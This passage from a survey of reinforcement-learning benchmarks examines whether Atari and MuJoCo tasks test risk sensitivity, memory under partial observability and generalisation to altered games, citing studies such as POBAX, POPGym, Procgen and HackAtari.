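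The obvious fixes mostly failed. Agents that Prasad trained to maximise CVaR made the same kind of error. Averaging the predictions of five networks reduced the errors and produced eight confirmed trade-offs in *Breakout*, but none in the other two games. Rescaling the predictions worked only by shrinking them until they no longer indicated any real trade-off.

### Was the test able to find real risk?

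A test that never confirms anything may itself be faulty, so Prasad checked this one on RiskyGrid, a ten-step corridor with known risks. At each step the agent chooses between a safe reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives either $0.5 + g$ or $0.5 - g$ with equal probability. Both options have the same average reward, so they differ only in risk whenever $g$ is above zero. The value of $g$ varies between 0 and 2 across columns, and the agent can see all the values.

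Prasad trained QR-DQN agents on this task and ran the same test on them. The test confirmed trade-offs in 143 of 147 states, and the other four had none to confirm because $g$ was zero. The predicted gaps correlated at 0.92 with the measured ones. In a version with gambles as small as 0.05, the test still confirmed at least 96 percent of the real trade-offs. QR-DQN can evidently learn about risk when the risk is clear, and the replays can detect it.

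Because of the control, the lack of confirmations in MinAtar is evidence about the games as well as the agents. In a typical state, the test could detect a gap of about 0.07 points, and the QR-DQN agents finished training with average scores of about 15 to 25 points. Any trade-offs the test missed were therefore probably small.

But Prasad changed only one action at a time and then let the agent continue with its usual policy, so the test can't rule out trade-offs between whole styles of play. A player who kept well away from danger throughout a game of *Seaquest* might give up points for a better worst case, even if no single cautious move made a measurable difference. The test could also miss very rare events. If something happens once in 10,000 replays, a run of 2,000 has about an 82 percent chance of missing it. This matters less in games where a single failure does little harm.

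### What happens if an agent acts on these predictions?

False predictions do harm only if they change a decision, so Prasad took the states with the strongest predictions and kept those where the two actions clearly differed in CVaR in the replays. For QR-DQN, this left 27 states in *Breakout*, 35 in *Seaquest* and 27 in *Asterix*. Prasad then compared choosing actions by predicted CVaR over the worst 10 percent of returns with choosing them by predicted average return.

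In *Breakout*, the CVaR predictions correctly identified the safer action 81 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the predicted averages. In *Seaquest*, they were right only 34 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, while the averages were right 63 percent of the time. The *Seaquest* figure for CVaR comes from few states and is barely statistically significant. The result was clearer when Prasad used the worst 25 percent of returns, where the predictions were right about 24 percent of the time. In *Asterix*, they were right about half the time.

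CVaR can differ clearly between two actions even in games with no confirmed trade-offs, probably because one action was better both in its tail and on average. The agent's predicted averages can also be wrong, so the success in *Breakout* may mean that the agent could identify the better action more reliably from its CVaR predictions than from those averages, and not that caution required giving up average return.

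The results also varied by algorithm. IQN's CVaR predictions helped in *Breakout* but did worse than its averages in *Asterix*, and C51's did worse in all three games. Prasad found no way to tell in advance which predictions to trust.

The evidence from full-sized Atari is thinner. Prasad tested one ready-made QR-DQN agent on *Breakout* and one on *Seaquest*, with 1,000 replays per action and 25 percent stickiness. In *Breakout*, the replays refuted all 14 of the strongest predictions: the predicted gaps averaged 0.184, and the measured gaps averaged 0.000. The *Seaquest* agent predicted much smaller gaps, and the replays refuted only 2 of 14. The replays confirmed no trade-offs in either game. But both agents were trained without sticky actions, so the risk they predicted could not have come from chance in the game. Prasad doesn't count this as an independent replication, and says the missing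 test is one on an Atari agent trained with sticky actions. The study also covers only a few of the roughly 60 games in common use, and no simulated robots.

### Sudden failures in simulated robots

The strongest evidence that averages hide rare bad outcomes comes from walking and running tasks. Rahn and colleagues, whose two hopping policies reacted so differently to single training updates, repeated the measurement on 600 policies saved from training runs with three standard algorithms, TD3, SAC and PPO. They tried 1,000 separate updates on each policy.

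They needed a measure of how often an update ruined a policy. They defined the left-tail probability of the returns $Y$ as

$$\mathrm{LTP}(Y) = \Pr\big[\,0 \le Y < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mode}(Y)\,\big]$$

The left-tail probability is the share of updates after which the robot earns less than half its most common return. This most common return, the mode, is estimated from the fullest bin of a histogram. The paper uses the mode instead of the mean because the failures themselves pull down the mean.

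For many policies the left-tail probability was well above zero, reaching roughly 10 percent. It differed greatly between policies with about the same mean return, so a table of means would not have shown the difference.

Rahn's team then compared successful and failed runs that started from the same original policy. The robots in the two kinds of run usually earned rewards at almost the same rate until one made a misstep. In Walker2d, the misstep ended the episode, and in HalfCheetah it often left the robot stuck. The low returns came from these sudden failures, not from a generally worse gait.

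All the randomness in this experiment comes from the training update. Every run began from the same reference pose, and both the physics and the policies were deterministic, so each updated policy would get the same return every time it was run. An agent can't manage this kind of risk by choosing more careful actions during an episode, because the return is already determined once the policy is fixed.

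The people who train the agent can manage tail risk, though. Rahn and colleagues modified TD3 so that, before accepting an update, it estimated the CVaR of the returns the policy might get after one further update. If the CVaR had dropped too far, it rejected the update. After only 40 update steps, this had lowered the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 had. They used CVaR rather than left-tail probability in the check because a policy that always performs badly also has a low left-tail probability.

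This kind of tail matters most if an agent keeps learning while in use, or if someone deploys whatever policy training ends with. Suppose the last update before testing has a 10 percent chance of ruining the policy. A study with five seeds then has a 59 percent chance of containing no ruined policy. If one does occur, it may appear in the paper only as a somewhat lower average and a wider error bar.

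It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary disturbances, such as a push or a slippery floor. Rahn's team suggest that policies on the edge of failure may also cope badly with these, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They ran most of the experiments in Brax, a faster simulator with its own versions of the MuJoCo tasks. They found similar variety on the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated-body tasks. In a smaller experiment with PPO on four Atari games, single updates again changed the returns considerably, although the distributions often had different shapes.

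### Why researchers build their own risky tasks

Researchers who develop risk-averse methods often build special tasks for them or alter standard ones. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests two new planning methods, CATSO and PATSO, on five tasks designed so that the action with the best average is not the one with the best CVaR. Three of the tasks come from earlier papers on risk. Both methods are forms of Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program simulates many possible futures before it acts. The standard version, UCT, keeps only an average for each action, whereas CATSO and PATSO keep a distribution and choose by CVaR.

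| Task | Safer choice | Riskier choice | Disasters per 200 test episodes: UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Level Risky Treasure | a certain 2 points | 40% chance of 500 points, otherwise -10 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous Vehicle | lanes with a fixed cost of 4 | roads that can cost as little as 1 or as much as 10 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Risky Shortcut Gridworld | a long way round | a short path where wind can push the agent off a cliff | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
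| Betting Game | small bets | large bets that can lead to bankruptcy | 21 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Guarded Maze | a long path | a short path past a guard, worth anything from -60 to 60 | 62 | 1.3 | 0 |

On most of these tasks, the methods that used CVaR had far fewer disasters, though CATSO did slightly worse than UCT on the driving task. But fewer disasters don't always mean better decisions. In the treasure task, many people would take the gamble, which is worth 194 points on average, but a cautious planner gives up nearly all of that to avoid a 60 percent chance of losing 10 points.

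The disasters in these tasks are also fairly common, occurring in about 1 to 60 percent of episodes with UCT. The tasks show whether a method responds to a trade-off that appears often in simulation, which is much easier than learning about a disaster that happens once in 10,000 episodes.

The earlier grid worlds of Théate and Ernst are even simpler, with only nine squares each, but they show that an agent can improve the lower tail of its returns while giving up little of the average. In one of them, DQN had an average return of 0.347 and a 10 percent quantile of -1.03. A risk-sensitive agent had almost the same average, 0.333, but its 10 percent quantile was 0.018. A benchmark that reported only averages would have ranked DQN slightly higher.

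The use of custom tasks is only indirect evidence that the standard ones lack trade-offs, because researchers would have good reasons to use small tasks even if Atari were full of risky choices. Small tasks take little compute, and researchers can work out the best cautious policy in advance, as Godbout and colleagues did for a grid with a short path beside lava and a longer path away from it.

Stronger evidence comes from researchers who use a standard task to measure averages and then change it to study risk. *PACER* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared its distributional method with others by average return on six ordinary MuJoCo tasks, but switched to a modified HalfCheetah to test it with CVaR. Hou's team likewise added artificial cost spikes to Hopper and Ant before measuring the worst episodes.

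Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Return Capping* why a change of this kind takes some care. They chose tasks where the best policy for CVaR differs from the best one for the average, and they wanted to include Lunar Lander, a standard task in which an agent lands a small spacecraft. An earlier study had added a random reward, averaging zero, for landing on the right-hand side. This made the right riskier but no more rewarding on average, so an agent could land on the left and do as well as possible by both measures.

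Mead and colleagues therefore added another 70 points for landing on the right. With their noise, the extra reward there averages 70 points overall but about -70 over the worst fifth of landings. The task only then gave an average-maximising agent a reason to go right and a cautious one a reason to go left.

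## Do these benchmarks test an agent that cannot see everything?

Atari is, strictly speaking, partially observable. The full state of a game is the 128 bytes of memory inside the console, but the agent receives only pictures of the screen (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015, *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*). Critics can still argue that in these benchmarks an agent can work out nearly all the missing information from the last few observations, so a high score doesn't require a long memory or any effort to gather information.

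### How much does an Atari agent miss?

An Atari agent usually receives four stacked images, which span about 16 frames, or roughly a quarter of a second of play. Changing the number of skipped or stacked frames strongly affected DQN's scores in the five games Castro tried. Castro therefore treats each image as an observation rather than a state, and treats frame skipping and stacking as ways to cope with partial observability.

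Castro also counts the rewards as partially observable, because clipping hides their size. Stacking frames doesn't help, because it gives the agent more images but leaves the rewards clipped.

A quarter of a second of images is enough for most games because the main thing missing from a single image is motion. Hausknecht and Stone looked at the 49 games that Mnih and colleagues had used and couldn't identify one that was still partially observable given the last four images. Blackjack would have been an exception, since the dealer's cards are hidden, but the Atari platform didn't support it at the time. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) describes even *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has many rooms, as nearly fully observable because the player's score and inventory are on screen.

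Hausknecht and Stone also built a version of DQN that sees one image at a time but has a recurrent layer, which carries a running summary from one step to the next. On nine ordinary Atari games, it did about as well on average as DQN with four stacked images. It was much better at *Frostbite* (2,875 points against 519) and much worse at *Beam Rider* (3,269 against 6,923). The recurrent layer could replace the stack but had no consistent advantage over it, as we would expect if nearly all the useful information were in the last few images.

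Atari agents also rarely have to act to find something out, because most of the games show the whole playing area on the screen. Outside Atari, getting information can take time or money, as when a doctor orders a test or a driver leans forward to see round a parked van.

### Hiding part of a simulated body's state

The standard MuJoCo tasks show the agent almost the full state, so researchers who want partial observability usually hide either the velocities or the positions. In Hopper, hiding the velocities removes six of the eleven numbers the agent observes, and hiding the positions removes five.

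If the velocities are missing, the agent can estimate them from two successive positions:

$$v_t \approx \frac{q_t - q_{t-1}}{\Delta t}$$

A Hopper step lasts 0.008 seconds. If a joint angle moves from 0.100 to 0.116 radians in one step, the agent needs to remember only one earlier observation to work out that the joint is turning at about 2 radians per second.

Missing positions are harder to recover, because the agent has to add up its velocities from the start of the episode:

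$$q_t \approx q_0 + \Delta t\,(v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_t)$$

Small errors build up in this sum, but the agent needs only a running total for each joint, and it starts from nearly the same pose every time. It never has to recall a particular event from long ago.

Morad and colleagues say that masked control tasks like these need only short-term memory, and one of their results suggests that some need even less. In a pole-balancing task with the positions hidden, an agent that had no memory but was given the number of steps since the start nearly solved the easy version. The researchers had not expected this, because the step count isn't enough to work out the position.

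### The T-maze

The T-maze is about the simplest task that requires an agent to remember an event. At the start, the agent sees a cue showing whether the reward will be up or down. It then walks along a corridor where every square looks the same, and has to turn up or down at the end.

Suppose that an agent acts only on its current observation and turns up at the junction with probability $u$. The junction looks the same whichever cue came first, so $u$ can't depend on the cue. If both cues are equally common, the agent's chance of turning the right way is

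$$\tfrac{1}{2}u + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-u) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Without memory, the agent is right half the time whatever value $u$ takes, and better vision, more training or a larger network can't change that. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the correct turn scores 4 and the wrong one scores −0.1. A memoryless agent that always reaches the junction averages 1.95, while one that remembers the cue gets 4. Frame stacking doesn't help in the paper's ten-square corridor, because the cue drops out of a four-observation stack long before the junction. Researchers can lengthen the corridor to test how long an agent's memory lasts.

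The agent must have no other way to store the cue. For example, if it could read a clock, it could waste one step at the start whenever the cue was "up", then go up at the junction if it arrived late.

### When does a higher score mean better memory?

A task that hides information can still be a poor test of memory, because the hidden information may not matter much or something else may limit the agent's score. Tao and colleagues propose checking whether an agent with more state information does better than one with less, other things roughly equal. If it does, they call the environment memory-improvable. The difference between the two agents' scores is how much a good memory could add. If that difference is very small, a new method that raises the score probably does so by some means other than better memory.

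They applied this idea to masked MuJoCo tasks, running 30 seeds of each agent. More often than not, a recurrent agent with half of the state hidden beat a memoryless agent with the full state, the opposite of what we would expect. On Ant and Walker, for example, recurrent agents that saw only positions outperformed memoryless agents that saw everything.

The recurrent agents outscored agents that could already see the hidden numbers, so recovering those numbers can't explain their advantage. Tao and colleagues attribute the result to the type of network, which can make learning easier for reasons unrelated to missing information. So if a paper reports that a new memory method scores higher on position-only Ant, readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from remembering.

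Ordinary training settings also had large effects. On velocity-only Walker, scores rose as the researchers widened the network from 32 to 64 to 256 units per layer, with smaller gains each time. In a maze task, agents generally did better when trained on 256 parallel copies of the environment than on 64, with the total number of steps fixed, so that they received fewer but larger updates. The researchers recommend choosing such settings once for each environment and using them for every method.

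*Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) showed how much implementation choices can distort a comparison. Researchers often used a plain recurrent agent as a baseline and reported that it did badly. Ni and colleagues found that almost all of these agents were built differently, and that most included choices that hurt their performance. Their more carefully built version beat the specialised methods on 18 of 21 environments, which came from six earlier papers and included simulated walking with parts of the state hidden.

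Several of the changes were simple. The part of the agent that chooses actions and the part that estimates their value got separate recurrent networks, because sharing one made learning harder. The length of history used in training and the choice of underlying algorithm also mattered. On some tasks, giving the agent its previous rewards as input raised its return by up to 30 percent. So some of the apparent progress on partial observability had come from comparisons with weak baselines.

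### Three levels of information in Battleship

Tao and colleagues explain their check with the game *Battleship*, in which the agent fires at squares on a grid until it has hit every part of every hidden ship. They distinguish three levels of information:

| Level | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| Least information | whether the last shot hit |
| Perfect memory | a grid of all its earlier hits and misses |
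| Full state | the same grid and the positions of the ships |

In this version of Battleship, the agent looks for four ships covering 14 squares of a 10-by-10 grid. It loses a point for every shot and gains 100 when it has hit all 14 squares. An agent that could see the ships would need 14 shots and score about 86. One that fired at random without repeating a square would need about 94 shots on average and score about 6.

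The full-state score is an unfair target because no amount of memory can reveal where the ships are before the agent has fired at them. The right target is the score of a good player with the second grid, who knows every past shot but still has to guess where the ships are. Tao and colleagues therefore used the average score of a strong hand-programmed strategy as their ceiling. Their software also blocks repeated shots, which reduces the agent's need to remember where it has fired.

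In POPGym's version of *Battleship*, Morad and colleagues found that agents with memory did hardly better than one without. They suspected that the learning algorithm, PPO, was responsible rather than the memory methods. Tao and colleagues also used PPO but tuned it for each environment, and all their memory methods improved on the memoryless agent. They attribute the earlier result to untuned settings. Memory can therefore look useless in a task simply because the agents were poorly trained.

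### The POBAX suite

Tao and colleagues sorted partial observability into eight common kinds, a list they don't claim is exhaustive. They then chose environments for a benchmark called POBAX (Partially Observable Benchmarks in JAX). JAX is a programming library that runs many simulations at once on graphics chips.

| Kind | What the agent lacks | Example | Covered in POBAX? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy features | exact readings | pole balancing with random sensor error | no |
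| Visual occlusion | a view of things that are blocked or far away | a maze seen from inside | yes |
| Object uncertainty and tracking | the condition or location of objects | testing rocks of unknown quality | yes |
| Spatial uncertainty | its own position, or a map | finding its way from a random start | yes |
| Moment features | positions or velocities | masked MuJoCo | yes |
| Unknown opposition | the other players' policies | games with several agents | no |
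| Episode nonstationarity | what has changed since the last episode | a goal that moves between episodes | yes |
| Needle in a haystack | an arbitrary sequence shown earlier | reciting a shuffled deck of cards backwards | no |

They left out noisy features because memoryless agents already do well on the usual examples, and unknown opposition because other benchmarks cover it. Reciting cards tests only the length of an agent's memory. (Tasks with levels the agent has never seen belong under episode nonstationarity, so poor generalisation is partly a problem of hidden information.)

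Single-frame Atari and masked MuJoCo mostly test only one of the eight kinds of partial observability, moment features. Tao and colleagues say that these two benchmarks still make up a substantial share of published tests of it.

POBAX also includes a task in which the agent must deliberately gather information. In RockSample, a rover gains 10 points for collecting a good rock and loses 10 for a bad one. It can spend a move on checking a rock from a distance $d$, and the reading is correct with probability

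$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + 2^{-d/d_{\max}}\big)$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the greatest possible distance. A check is always right next to the rock and right 75 percent of the time from the far end of the grid. If half the rocks are good, collecting one blindly is worth nothing on average, but collecting one after a single good reading from maximum distance is worth $0.75 \times 10 - 0.25 \times 10 = 5$ points. The rover has to decide which checks are worth a move and remember the readings until it arrives.

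Tao and colleagues tested three memory methods on the suite. The first was PPO with a recurrent network. The second added a penalty for disagreement between two ways of estimating future reward, which is a sign that information is missing. The third was Transformer-XL, which uses a window of stored past inputs. Averaged over 30 seeds, all three did better than the memoryless agent in every environment and worse than the agent with more information, as we would expect if memory was helping but still had room to improve.

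The suite includes velocity-only Walker and HalfCheetah because these two masked tasks did show a gap. In both, Tao and colleagues also gave the full-state agent a recurrent network, which did better than a memoryless one and makes the comparison fairer.

Other gaps in POBAX are harder to interpret. In its visual versions of HalfCheetah and Ant, the less informed agent gets a small picture, while the better informed one gets a list of 18 or 27 numbers. Some of the difference must come from the difficulty of learning from pictures. In the survival game Crafter, the researchers created a gap by blanking out the player's inventory. This is a valid test of whether the agent can remember what it is carrying, but it doesn't show that the original game needed more memory.

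### How other benchmarks separate memory from skill

Morad and colleagues released POPGym in 2023 with the largest comparison of memory methods up to that time, covering 15 environments, 13 kinds of agent and more than 1,700 training runs. On a scale from -1 to 1, a simple recurrent network called a GRU had the highest overall average, 0.349, while the memoryless agent averaged 0.067. But the memoryless agent scored highest on almost all the maze tasks.

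An agent can explore many mazes without memory by following a wall, with an occasional random move to stop it going in circles. Mazes were the most common test of memory when this was found, so earlier studies that used only mazes may not have tested memory. Even a maze that does require memory may not require much. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) uses CheeseMaze, a 1993 task in which 11 locations produce only seven different observations. Agents did badly with a window of one step and much better with two, but four steps added little more.

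Wang, He and colleagues (2025) made a much more controlled comparison in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*. They built ten small Atari-style games, each in two versions with the same rules, actions and picture format. One version shows everything that matters and the other hides some of it. Frame stacking can solve only two of the ten versions that hide information, a *Breakout* with a disappearing ball and a *Skittles* with flickering obstacles, because the other eight require information from anywhere in the episode.

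The twins make it possible to split a score into parts. Let $J$ be the average return, and let "full" and "hidden" stand for the two twins:

$$\text{observability gap} = J(\text{memory, full}) - J(\text{memory, hidden})$$

$$\text{memory bias} = J(\text{memory, full}) - J(\text{no memory, full})$$

The gap is the cost of having to infer what is missing. The bias is the effect of adding a memory network where there is nothing to remember. Rearranging the two definitions gives

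$$J(\text{memory, hidden}) = J(\text{no memory, full}) + \text{bias} - \text{gap}$$

so two agents can get the same score on the hidden version for different reasons. Two of the seven memory networks they tested scored 0.469 and 0.471, which looks like a tie. But the gap of the first was 0.090 smaller and its bias was 0.091 worse. It was better at recovering hidden information and lost the whole advantage because it was harder to train.

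The bias was negative for all seven networks, whereas in Tao's MuJoCo experiments a recurrent network often seemed to help for reasons other than memory. The direction evidently depends on the task and the training method. The return on a partially observable task therefore does not by itself measure memory.

Wang, He and colleagues also found that memory creates a weakness. When they added noise to a single image, the disturbance could stay in a recurrent agent's memory and change its choices long afterwards, whereas a memoryless agent would have recovered at the next clear image.

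Newer benchmarks test what an agent does with its memories. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) extended the T-maze into a chain of corridors, each with a new cue that cancels the last one. If the cues were random, an agent that kept relying on the first cue would be right only about half the time after the first junction. In their harder task, Color-Cubes, coloured cubes occasionally jump to new positions. At the hardest level, the agent sees the new positions but not the colours, so it must infer which cube moved. Older recurrent networks were best at replacing outdated information. Transformer-based agents often failed when a task required more than simple recall.

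Robotics researchers have also started to vary what information is hidden while keeping the rest of a task fixed. *Memory-T-Bench*, from *Remember what you did?* (2026), has four versions of an object-pushing task with the same physics but different kinds of partial observability. Some require the robot to track its progress, and others require it to learn from a failed attempt. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) adds another benchmark for robot manipulation.

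### Could researchers just mask Atari?

Castro responds to critics of Atari by arguing that researchers can extend it, for example by hiding part of the screen, and still keep the advantages of familiar, independently designed games. This is a good reason to prefer a modified Atari, provided that the modified games are memory-improvable, meaning that agents can do better on them by using memory.

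The simplest way to make an Atari game partially observable is to remove the frame stack. This hides motion, but an agent can recover most of it by remembering one or two earlier images. Hausknecht and Stone also made the games flicker, so that each screen is blank with probability one half. The chance that at least two screens are visible is 69 percent over the last four screens and 99 percent over the last ten, so flickering only slightly lengthens the memory an agent needs.

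We can apply the memory-improvable test to their recurrent agent, which they trained on both the ordinary and the flickering versions of nine games. *Frostbite* and *Beam Rider* pass, because flickering cut the agent's score from 2,875 to 414 in *Frostbite* and from 3,269 to 618 in *Beam Rider*. *Asteroids* and *Centipede* fail, at least for this agent. It scored 1,020 in *Asteroids* with every screen visible and 1,032 with half of them blank, and its average in *Centipede* rose with flickering. Across ten flickering games, the recurrent agent had no systematic advantage over one with stacked images, although it clearly won at *Pong*, by 12.1 to -9.9.

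Shao, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Mask Atari for Deep Reinforcement Learning as POMDP Benchmarks*, made a more demanding version, in which the agent sees the game only through a window that it moves around. The standard window is 100 pixels square, or about 30 percent of the screen. The agent has to decide where to look as well as how to play, which ordinary Atari never asks of it. They trained an agent with four stacked images and a recurrent agent on ten games, with and without the mask. Five of the games show the range of results:

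| Game | Stacked images, full screen | Stacked images, masked | Recurrent, full screen | Recurrent, masked | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asteroids* | 1,844 | 1,362 | 1,786 | 1,452 | 719 |
| *Beam Rider* | 5,486 | 445 | 5,215 | 454 | 364 |
| *Breakout* | 381 | 119 | 369 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| *Centipede* | 3,171 | 2,665 | 4,541 | 3,252 | 2,091 |
| *Q\*bert* | 9,248 | 549 | 5,173 | 187 | 164 |

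Both agents scored lower with the mask in all ten games. Shao and colleagues could explain the gap in *Beam Rider*. Enemy ships fire from about 100 pixels away, so an agent that keeps the window on its own ship sees the bullets but not the enemies. A window of 130 pixels shows both, and in a separate test the score rose from 427 to 1,498 with the larger window.

But a masked agent also has to choose how to move the window, which multiplies its possible actions and makes learning harder. When the researchers gave agents a second window in four of the games, scores rose in two and fell in the other two, and they suspected that the extra actions had offset the extra information. Some of the gap may therefore come from the larger set of actions rather than from what the agent can't see.

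Memory didn't reliably close the gap either. With the mask on, the recurrent agent beat the other agent in five games and lost in five. It won *Centipede* by 587 points, but it had won by 1,370 with the full screen, so we can't attribute the masked win to memory. Its losses are also weak evidence against memory, because Shao and colleagues updated the agent after every five decisions, which gave it only a short history from which to learn what to remember. Ni and colleagues found that the length of history used in training matters a great deal.

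Masked Atari is therefore a plausible test of hidden information, but nobody has properly calibrated it yet. A fairer comparison would give the full-screen agent the same window controls, which wouldn't change what it sees, and would tune both agents for each game. Researchers could then keep the games that still showed a performance gap and drop those without one, such as flickering *Asteroids*.

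## Do high scores survive small changes to the task?

Researchers usually test an Atari or MuJoCo agent on the same task it trained on. The score measures how well the agent does on that task, but not how it does it. Suppose an agent has learned to drive very well round one simulated track. It may be steering by the road, it may have memorised when to turn, or it may turn left whenever it sees a certain tree, because on this track the tree stands just before a left bend. The lap time would be the same in each case. To find out which method the agent uses, we have to change the task, for instance by adding a random delay, building a new track or removing the tree.

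### Agents that replay a memorised game

Machado and colleagues tested how well a program can score by memorising button presses when sticky actions are off and an Atari game is fully predictable. Their program, the Brute, records every sequence of actions it has tried and follows the best one so far, occasionally taking a random action in case it leads to a better score. It never learns what anything on the screen means, yet an earlier study had found that it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

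Machado's team ran the Brute and DQN on five games, with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, predictable game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, predictable game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

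In the predictable versions of *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN. With sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapsed, because a memorised sequence goes wrong once a button press arrives late. DQN did about as well as before.

Both programs trained afresh in each setting, so the table shows that DQN can learn when a game is unpredictable, but not that an agent trained on a predictable game would cope with an unpredictable one. Machado and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone with HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks. Networks that had evolved without randomness did much worse when the researchers added a small amount.

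Sticky actions stop an agent from relying purely on a memorised sequence of actions, but the agent still meets the same mazes, enemies and colours in every episode.

### How many levels does an agent need?

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun to test agents on levels they had not seen in training. The player starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A program generates the levels, so their number is unlimited. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels, using both the small network from DQN and a larger one from the IMPALA agent. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents completed, averaged over five seeds.

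| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the agents completed nearly all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. The larger network did almost as well on new levels as on training levels once it had trained on 4,000, while the smaller network needed about 16,000. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 percent of those mazes but 87 percent of new ones.

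With the small network, the agent trained on only 100 levels scored highest on its training levels and lowest on new ones. A researcher who tested only on the training levels, as is normal on Atari, would have picked the agent that generalised worst.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on those levels and on new ones. To imitate Atari training, the researchers also put the levels in a fixed order. An agent always began on the first level, moved on when it completed one, and went back to the start when it failed. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels, but their scores on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing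 about the game in general.

The Procgen team argue that sticky actions only superficially address this problem, because the agent still meets nearly identical situations. This is plausible for Atari, but the experiment used other games, with levels designed to differ a lot, so a direct test has to change the Atari games themselves.

### Making Atari games easier

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so researchers can't edit it directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the games by overwriting values in the console's memory while they run. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten bytes of memory hold the colours of the cars, and setting all ten to zero turns every car black.

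In a 2025 study, Delfosse and colleagues used an enlarged set of more than 200 such variations. Some earlier studies had tested agents on harder versions of their games, where a lower score might only mean the game was harder. Delfosse's team mostly made the games easier or changed something that shouldn't matter, and used human players to check that the changes were harmless.

The researchers tested six deep-learning methods: DQN, three methods that build on it (M-DQN, i-DQN and C51), PPO, and IMPALA, which was designed for training on many machines at once. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, with sticky actions, and had not trained on the changed ones. For the human comparison, the researchers chose 15 games and one variation of each. They recruited people online, and 128 remained in the final analysis. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes,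 played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the changed version for 15 minutes.

A change can make points easier or harder to get even for a player who presses buttons at random. The researchers therefore subtracted the random score $R$ from the player's score $M$ in both versions:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{changed}} - R_{\text{changed}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

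For example, IMPALA scored 17,421 on the original *River Raid* and 1,656 on the changed version, while random play scored 1,534 and 520 respectively. IMPALA's lead over random play fell 93 percent, from 15,887 points to 1,136.

The raw scores for nine of the games were:

| Game | What changed | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kangaroo* | no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
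| *Seaquest* | no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| *River Raid* | player can shoot only at unavoidable obstacles | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| *Freeway* | all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| *Breakout* | paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| *Boxing* | player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| *Pong* | opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
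| *Space Invaders* | shields three pixels further right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| *Ms Pac-Man* | different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA held up best of the six methods, but its score still fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games. Human players' scores improved on 13 of the games. In *Boxing*, a change of colour alone made two near-perfect agents lose.

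One of IMPALA's ten losses, apparently *Bowling*, is questionable. IMPALA's raw score there rose from 45 to 62, but random play scored higher in both versions, rising from 63 to 90, so the formula counts the result as a loss of more than half. The other nine losses are clear. There were also large gains. In a version of *Asterix* with a different character, IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218, far more than the change in random play could explain.

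These results show only how much each player's score changed. IMPALA still scored well above the human players, who were beginners, on the changed versions of *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Space Invaders*.

### The Pong agent that watches the wrong paddle

The *Pong* result is the clearest example of an accidental cue. The computer opponent moves its paddle up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can learn to position its own paddle by watching the opponent's, and this works very well in the ordinary game.

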